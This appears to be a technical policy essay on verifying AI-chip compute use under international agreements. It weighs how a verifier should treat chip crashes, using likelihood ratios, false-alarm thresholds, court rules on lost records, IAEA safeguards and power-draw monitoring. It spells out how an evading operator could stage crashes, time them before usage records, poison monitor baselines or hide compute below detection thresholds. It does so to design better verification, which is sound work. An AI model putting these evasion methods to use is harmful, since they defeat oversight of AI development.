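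Operators choose which failure data to publish. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's training of Gemini 2.5 achieved 93% "goodput", the share of normal training progress that remains after failures and recovery. That figure could reflect many short stops or a few long ones. *Aurora* (2025) describes a supercomputer's failure rates as similar to those of AI training clusters but gives no number.

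Reliability engineers also focus on lost training time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents over three months, including 203 operating-system crashes, 76 cases of an unavailable GPU, and 9,582 deliberate restarts to change code or data. The incidents come from 778,135 jobs of many sizes, so the job count does not give a rate per chip. The deliberate restarts show that honest operators often interrupt their own work, usually without needing to reset a chip.

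The recorded causes are often uncertain. Kokolis and colleagues describe attributing failures as difficult and noisy, partly because a healthy GPU may report an error while it waits for a faulty one. Lablup found 21 failures when it examined them server by server, but error codes identified the server and the time in only ten. A verifier who demanded an error code for every unclean shutdown would therefore reject many honest explanations.

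The operators in these studies were trying to keep their chips running and had no usage meter to evade. Their data can help estimate how often chips stop uncleanly under honest operators, but include no known staged crashes to compare with an operator's record.

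## Whether repeated crashes should count as evidence of evasion

A verifier that sees one chip crash five times in a month needs to know how likely that count is if the crashes are accidental and how likely it is if they are staged, but it has no data on staged crashes. It could apply a penalty for each crash without treating any as evidence of evasion, treat a high count as a reason to inspect, or presume that the chip worked at full capacity during any unexplained gap in its record.

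### The case for each rule

A fixed charge for each crash does not treat the crash as evidence of evasion. Reservation keeps a power cut from hiding any compute use, so the verifier does not need to know why the power failed, what the operator intended or how often chips crash in honest use. The TPM's penalty for unclean shutdowns works much the same way.

This rule depends on the meter working correctly. An operator trying to corrupt a counter by interrupting its writes may need many attempts, and each one adds at most an hour to the recorded use. If a chip crashes 50 times in a week, up to 50 hours are added to its record, and the operator gets no visible benefit. Either the chip is faulty or someone is attacking the meter, and a verifier who only counts the added hours won't find out which.

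Frequent crashes are weak evidence of evasion but cheap to follow up, so they suit a rule that triggers an inspection without imposing a penalty. The operator of a chip that crashes unusually often has to admit an inspector, who can read the meter's memory, test its capacitor or replace the chip.

The case for presuming full use is that the operator controls the evidence. The operator chooses the power supply and can install batteries, keep spare copies of the record and save the broken part. When nothing trustworthy survives a crash, the verifier cannot tell a staged crash from a real one. One side has to bear the loss, and the presumption places it on the operator because only the operator can prevent it.

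Proposals for treaties already tend to hold gaps in verification against the operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting in which the operator has to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further. If its technical body judges that verification cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off.

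Under reservation, a short gap already counts as full use, up to one block. Different rules apply to longer outages. At the IBM failure rates that *ReviveMoE* cites, two-week repairs (an illustrative figure) would keep between 0.9% and 2.3% of the hardware out of service at any time. Presuming full use during these repairs would count all of that hardware as running unless the operator could prove that it was off.

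"Full use" can mean that a chip is busy the whole time or that it performs every operation it is capable of. A chip can be busy for a whole hour while performing well under half of those operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that if a cautious verifier assumes high efficiency, honest operators may be unable to account for all the computing it attributes to them. Counting chip-hours instead of operations avoids this problem.

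### What a crash count proves

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change the verifier's opinion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the operator is evading, divided by the probability of seeing it if the operator is honest:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | evading) / P(evidence | honest).

Suppose honest chips crash three times a year, or 0.25 times a month, and an evading operator adds an average of three staged crashes a month to a chip. If crashes are independent and happen at a steady rate, they follow the Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly n crashes in a month with an average of μ is

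e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

Three crashes in a month then have a probability of 0.2% on an honest chip and 22% on a misused one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 109. The probability that the chip is being misused also depends on the verifier's estimate before the crashes. If the verifier thought that the operator was misusing one chip in 10,000, the crashes raise the probability for this chip to only about 1%. If the estimate was one in 100, they raise it to 52%.

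The ratio also depends heavily on the honest crash rate. At two crashes a year, the top of the range measured in most recent fleets, the same three crashes give a ratio of about 340. At 0.1 a year the ratio is over two million, and at 15 a year, which one older fleet may have reached, it is only two. A verifier who does not know which rate applies therefore cannot tell whether three crashes are nearly conclusive evidence of evasion or almost no evidence at all.

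### Where to set the threshold

An inspection rule must set the number of crashes at which the verifier flags a chip. If a chip averages three crashes a year for reasons other than evasion, it has a 77.9% chance of no crashes in a given month, a 19.5% chance of one, a 2.4% chance of two and a 0.22% chance of three or more. Flagging chips that crash three or more times in a month would therefore produce about 22 false alarms a month in a fleet of 10,000.

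| Honest crashes per chip per year | False alarms a month if three crashes raise a flag | False alarms a month if four do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | Practically none |
| 2 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 (assumed so far) | 22 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 1,315 | 383 |

Nuclear inspectors face the same choice. According to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's statistical tests for missing nuclear material generally allow a false-alarm probability of around 1%. A verifier who applied that rate separately to each of 10,000 chips every month would get about 100 false alarms a month. To keep the monthly chance of any false alarm in the fleet below 1%, the verifier would have to wait until one chip crashed six times in a month, assuming each chip has three honest crashes a year.

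These figures assume that all chips are equally reliable, which they are not. If chips averaged one crash a year and their crashes were as concentrated as the server failures that Ma and colleagues studied, flagging every chip that crashed three times in a month would raise about 47 false alarms in the fleet, compared with 0.9 if the chips were equally reliable. Most of the alarms would come from the same few hundred bad chips month after month, so the verifier could inspect each chip once and then ask the operator to repair or retire it.

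The verifier might instead compare each chip with its own history, but the operator controls that history. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how an operator can spoil a baseline. Kimpson built a monitor that learned the electrical pattern of permitted work on one GPU and raised an alarm at anything else. Adding 18 five-second samples of forbidden training to the 340 that set the alarm level reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, without causing any alarms on permitted work. A crash threshold has the same weakness. An operator could restart its chips often and harmlessly in the first year, then stage crashes that help it evade detection in the second without exceeding its usual rate. The baseline should come from several operators or from the manufacturer's tests.

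### How much an operator could hide below the threshold

If three crashes in a month raise a flag, an operator can stage up to two a month on each chip without being flagged. These crashes hide no work if the chip uses reservation. If the chip instead records hourly after the work, they can hide up to two hours per chip each month, or 20,000 chip-hours across the fleet, which is about 27 chips running full time. With daily records, they can hide up to 480,000 chip-hours a month, or about 660 chips running full time. Raising the threshold to four crashes would increase each figure by half.

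Whether that matters depends on what the operator wants to do with the time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the Nvidia A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations a second in a common training format. At that rate, which real training does not reach, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 8.9 million chip-hours. Two staged crashes a month on every chip would provide 2.7% of those chip-hours in a year if records are hourly, and 65% if they are daily.

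Flags on single chips would also miss the most obvious sign of evasion, a jump in the fleet's total crashes. An operator who staged two crashes a month on every chip would add 20,000 crashes to a monthly total that is normally about 2,500. If crashes were independent, chance alone would rarely move that total by more than about 100, so the verifier should also set a limit for the whole fleet.

However, the verifier has to know the normal number of crashes, which could be anywhere from 83 to 1,667 a month if each chip crashes between 0.1 and 2 times a year. If the verifier allows for the higher figure and the operator's chips are as reliable as the lower one implies, the operator can stage almost 1,600 crashes a month unnoticed. That would hide the work of about two chips running full time if records are hourly, or about 52 if they are daily. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent diversion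 into MUF ("material unaccounted for"), in which a state removes material and relies on measurement error to cover the loss. The IAEA's glossary points out that poor measurements make this easier. Better data on genuine crashes would similarly reduce what an operator could hide.

### Outages that affect many chips

Crashes are often not independent. If the site loses power once in a month, every chip records one crash and needs only two more to reach three. At the assumed rate, false alarms rise from 22 to 265. A second outage in the same month raises them to about 2,200, and a third flags the entire fleet.

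One remedy is to count a burst of crashes as a single event. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes research on storage servers that grouped failures less than 120 seconds apart. Only about 8% of unrelated failures were grouped by chance. The illustrative fleet has a crash every 17 or 18 minutes, so about 20% of its unrelated crashes would fall within two minutes of another. The verifier should therefore also check whether the chips that crashed share a rack or a power feed.

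Physical location alone may not explain which chips fail together. Heat spreads between neighbouring cabinets, but the job scheduler determines which GPUs are heavily used, and it may assign one job to GPUs that are far apart. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analysed seven years of GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer using both the physical distance between GPUs and their distance in the machine's network.

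Excusing bursts also gives operators a way to hide use. An operator who records each hour's use after the work is done could switch off the whole site just before the records are due. This would hide almost 10,000 chip-hours and count as only one event. The verifier should excuse a burst only if someone other than the operator, such as the electricity company, confirms the outage.

### When crashes happen, and on which chips

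An accidental crash can come at any point between two records, but a staged one hides the most compute use if it comes just before a record is due. With hourly records, an accidental crash has a one in 12 chance of falling in the last five minutes. If an evading operator always cuts the power in those five minutes, each crash there has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of evasion, and three have a ratio of 1,728, compared with 109 for the number of crashes alone. Multiplied together, the two ratios would raise the probability of evasion from one in 10,000 to about 95%.

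The operator can defeat this test by cutting the power at random moments, but each crash then hides half an hour on average instead of almost an hour, so the test reduces the gain even when it catches nobody. The verifier also needs to know when the power failed. A chip that loses everything since its last record can show only when it restarted, so the verifier must get the time of the failure from an outside power meter or from a last entry written with hold-up energy.

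With reservation, a crash is most suspicious when it interrupts a write. The illustrative fleet should have an accidental torn write only about once in 24 years, so three in a month on the same chip would be far stronger evidence of an attack on the meter than 50 ordinary crashes. The verifier would first have to rule out a fault that makes the chip crash whenever it reserves time for a new job.

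Whether the chip was busy when it crashed also matters. Crashing an idle chip hides nothing, so an evading operator would do it only as camouflage. If chips are busy 60% of the time and honest crashes are equally likely at any time, ten crashes that all hit busy chips have a likelihood ratio of about 165 in favor of evasion. But heavy load may itself cause crashes, as the staff of the Delta system suspected. If 90% of honest crashes happen under load, the ratio falls to about three. The verifier should therefore compare crashes per hour of work among chips that do similar jobs.

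Accidental faults are easier to tell apart from evasion in a large training job. A fault in one GPU usually leaves the other GPUs' records intact, but an operator who wants to hide the job has to erase the latest work from the records of every chip in it. If a thousand chips lost power together while the rest of the site stayed on, the operator would need a good explanation.

### How courts treat lost records

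Courts sometimes assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, which is called an adverse inference. Before December 2015, US federal appeals courts disagreed on whether carelessness was enough to justify one. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had held that it could be, as had the D.C. Circuit in at least one situation.

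A change to the federal rules settled the question for electronic records. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the new text and the drafting committee's explanation. The court works through a series of conditions:

1. The party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost it.
2. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source. If someone can, the court takes no further measures.
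3. If the loss harmed the other side, the court may do what is needed to cure the harm, but no more.
4. Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

The committee's reasoning closely matches the likelihood ratio described above. People who destroy records on purpose usually do so because the contents would hurt them. Carelessness, even gross carelessness, "does not logically support that inference", because careless people lose helpful records as well as harmful ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

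By that standard, a crash count alone would not justify presuming the worst about an operator. The rule also excuses losses that happen despite reasonable precautions, such as when a computer room floods, although a court may ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. An operator that declined to buy batteries after its third outage would have a weaker excuse than one that lost records in its first outage.

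Supporters of a presumption of full use can reply that adding an hour to a total does not accuse the operator of anything, and that the operator would have agreed to the charge before installing the chips. This is persuasive for small charges, but the US rule does not allow a court to impose a severe penalty under a milder name. Allman (2024) notes that even "curative" measures require intent if they amount to a sanction. By analogy, a verifier who charged an operator for a month of full use after every unexplained gap, and so pushed it over a legal limit, would be punishing it without having shown intent.

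A lawsuit concerns past events, and a company may not have expected anyone to want a particular file, whereas a chip's operator knows from the start that the verifier will want every entry. That justifies expecting more care from the operator, but it doesn't make a crash any more likely to be deliberate.

### How nuclear inspectors treat a gap in surveillance

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspections. As long as they work, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge, meaning it can rely on its earlier measurements because it knows nobody has touched the material. If a camera loses power, the agency may lose that continuity.

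The IAEA's glossary states that an anomaly from a camera or seal does not necessarily mean that someone has removed material. Inspectors resolve the anomaly by remeasuring the material. Where that would be difficult, the agency normally installs two surveillance measures from the start, in case one fails. Its equipment also regularly sends data on its condition, so the agency can notice a fault in time to act.

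This is close to an inspection trigger, but the IAEA does not excuse gaps indefinitely. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, the agency may conclude that declared material is unaccountably missing. It also lists failure to achieve one of its objectives in a country as a possible anomaly, whatever the reason.

Once a usage record is lost, nobody can go back and measure the computing it covered, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium again after a camera fails. Losing the record is more like losing camera footage of a workshop. Bloomberg (2021) reported in September that Iran had shown inspectors four surveillance cameras from a centrifuge workshop, one of them destroyed and another badly damaged. The destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were missing. The agency's director general, Rafael Mariano Grossi, wrote that it could not at that time recover continuity of knowledge over the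 activities those cameras had recorded.

The second measure and the regular health reports are therefore the parts of the nuclear model that are useful for AI chips, and both have to be in place before the crash. Ansari also models hardware governance on the IAEA, arguing that chips need to reveal tampering but don't have to make it impossible.

### Checking the operator's explanation

The simplest supporting evidence is a signed count of unclean shutdowns. If the meter keeps this count permanently and includes it in its signed reports, the operator cannot hide a crash or invent one later. The count does not show why a chip crashed, but it can be used to test the operator's explanation. If the operator blames a failed power feed to a rack of 64 chips, all 64 counts should have risen by one. If only the 12 chips running a particular job show a crash, the explanation is wrong.

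Records from neighbouring chips can confirm a fault in a single GPU too. If the GPU was part of a synchronised job, they should show that the other chips stopped work at about the same time. The operator might also be able to produce the broken part, since Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of interruptions in their large training job to hardware.

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) studied more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance and found that unusual temperatures, power readings or error codes often preceded four kinds of fault. Such signs support the explanation that a crash was genuine, but the operator controls the software that reports them. Many genuine crashes also leave no clear error code, so the absence of warning signs should be treated as only weak evidence of evasion.

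Business records offer another check on cloud providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of allocation logs and bills, which could reveal that a provider charged a customer for an hour missing from the usage record. A company hiding its own work would have no customer bill for that work.

#### What power data can and cannot confirm

Electricity data are the most valuable outside evidence because the verifier can own the meter. They answer some questions much better than others.

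Power measurements can confirm that a server was off. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on what it had just been doing. If an operator claims that a server was dead for four hours, a draw like that during those hours contradicts the claim.

A claim that the chip was on but idle is harder to check. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the maximum amount of hidden computing that a power reading could miss. Their figures imply a limit of about 26% of normal capacity for a supposedly idle A100, because a warm idle chip can draw the same power as a cooler one doing a little work in a low-energy number format. For a chip that is also doing declared work, the limit rises to 116% in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because the low-energy format allows more operations per second. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, reduce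 the limit to 5.9%.

Power data can also help identify the type of work. Large training runs alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, which makes a site's electricity use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use this pattern to detect training in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of disguised runs. The method is therefore better suited to a long gap than to the last few minutes before a crash, and nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre.

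A sensor on each chip's power supply can react faster. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifier could instead check only the hour of sensor data before each crash. About 280 of the fleet's 2,500 monthly crashes would then follow a false alarm by chance, so an alarm in that hour would have a likelihood ratio of about nine in favor of hidden training. These estimates are rough because the false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm. The monitor detects undeclared kinds of work, so it would miss permitted work that went uncounted.

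Kimpson recommends testing such a monitor by running known training and checking that it raises an alarm. A verifier could test its crash rules the same way, by cutting power to some chips at times the operator does not know in advance. These tests would also provide the examples of staged crashes that field data lack.

### Poor power grids and old hardware

Harsh rules fall hardest on operators whose chips crash often for reasons the operators cannot easily change. If a site loses power for four hours every week, each chip has 52 unclean shutdowns a year. A rule that flags three crashes a month would flag every chip almost every month. Presuming full use during the outages would add 208 hours per chip each year, or 2.4% of the year, even though the chips had no electricity. One-hour reservations would add at most 52 hours, or 0.6%, and ten-minute blocks would reduce that to 0.1% if the memory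 could withstand the extra writes.

Age has a similar effect. *AIReSim* (2026) describes the usual "bathtub" pattern, in which systematic hardware faults are most common when equipment is new and when it is old. A threshold based on machines between those ages would therefore flag many honest operators who had just installed their chips or could not afford to replace old ones.

Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false positives among the design goals for their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, to avoid disrupting AI developers, but they do not specify a rate. The tolerable rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Twenty-two false alarms a month might be acceptable if each leads to a short inspection. Crashes alone should never permanently disable a chip, which is their strongest response to tampering, because at that rate the operator would lose 2.6% of the fleet every year.

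Petrie and Aarne also roughly guess that a burden becomes significant when it raises costs by 1–2% in typical cases, or by 5% where regulation requires the system. If overcounting an operator's computing by some percentage costs it about as much as losing that percentage, a fixed charge with one-hour blocks stays below the 1–2% threshold even with an outage every week. An operator with a poor grid could accept that charge without proving the cause of each outage. The verifier could then reserve inspections for patterns that a poor grid does not explain, such as repeated torn writes or crashes confined to a single job.
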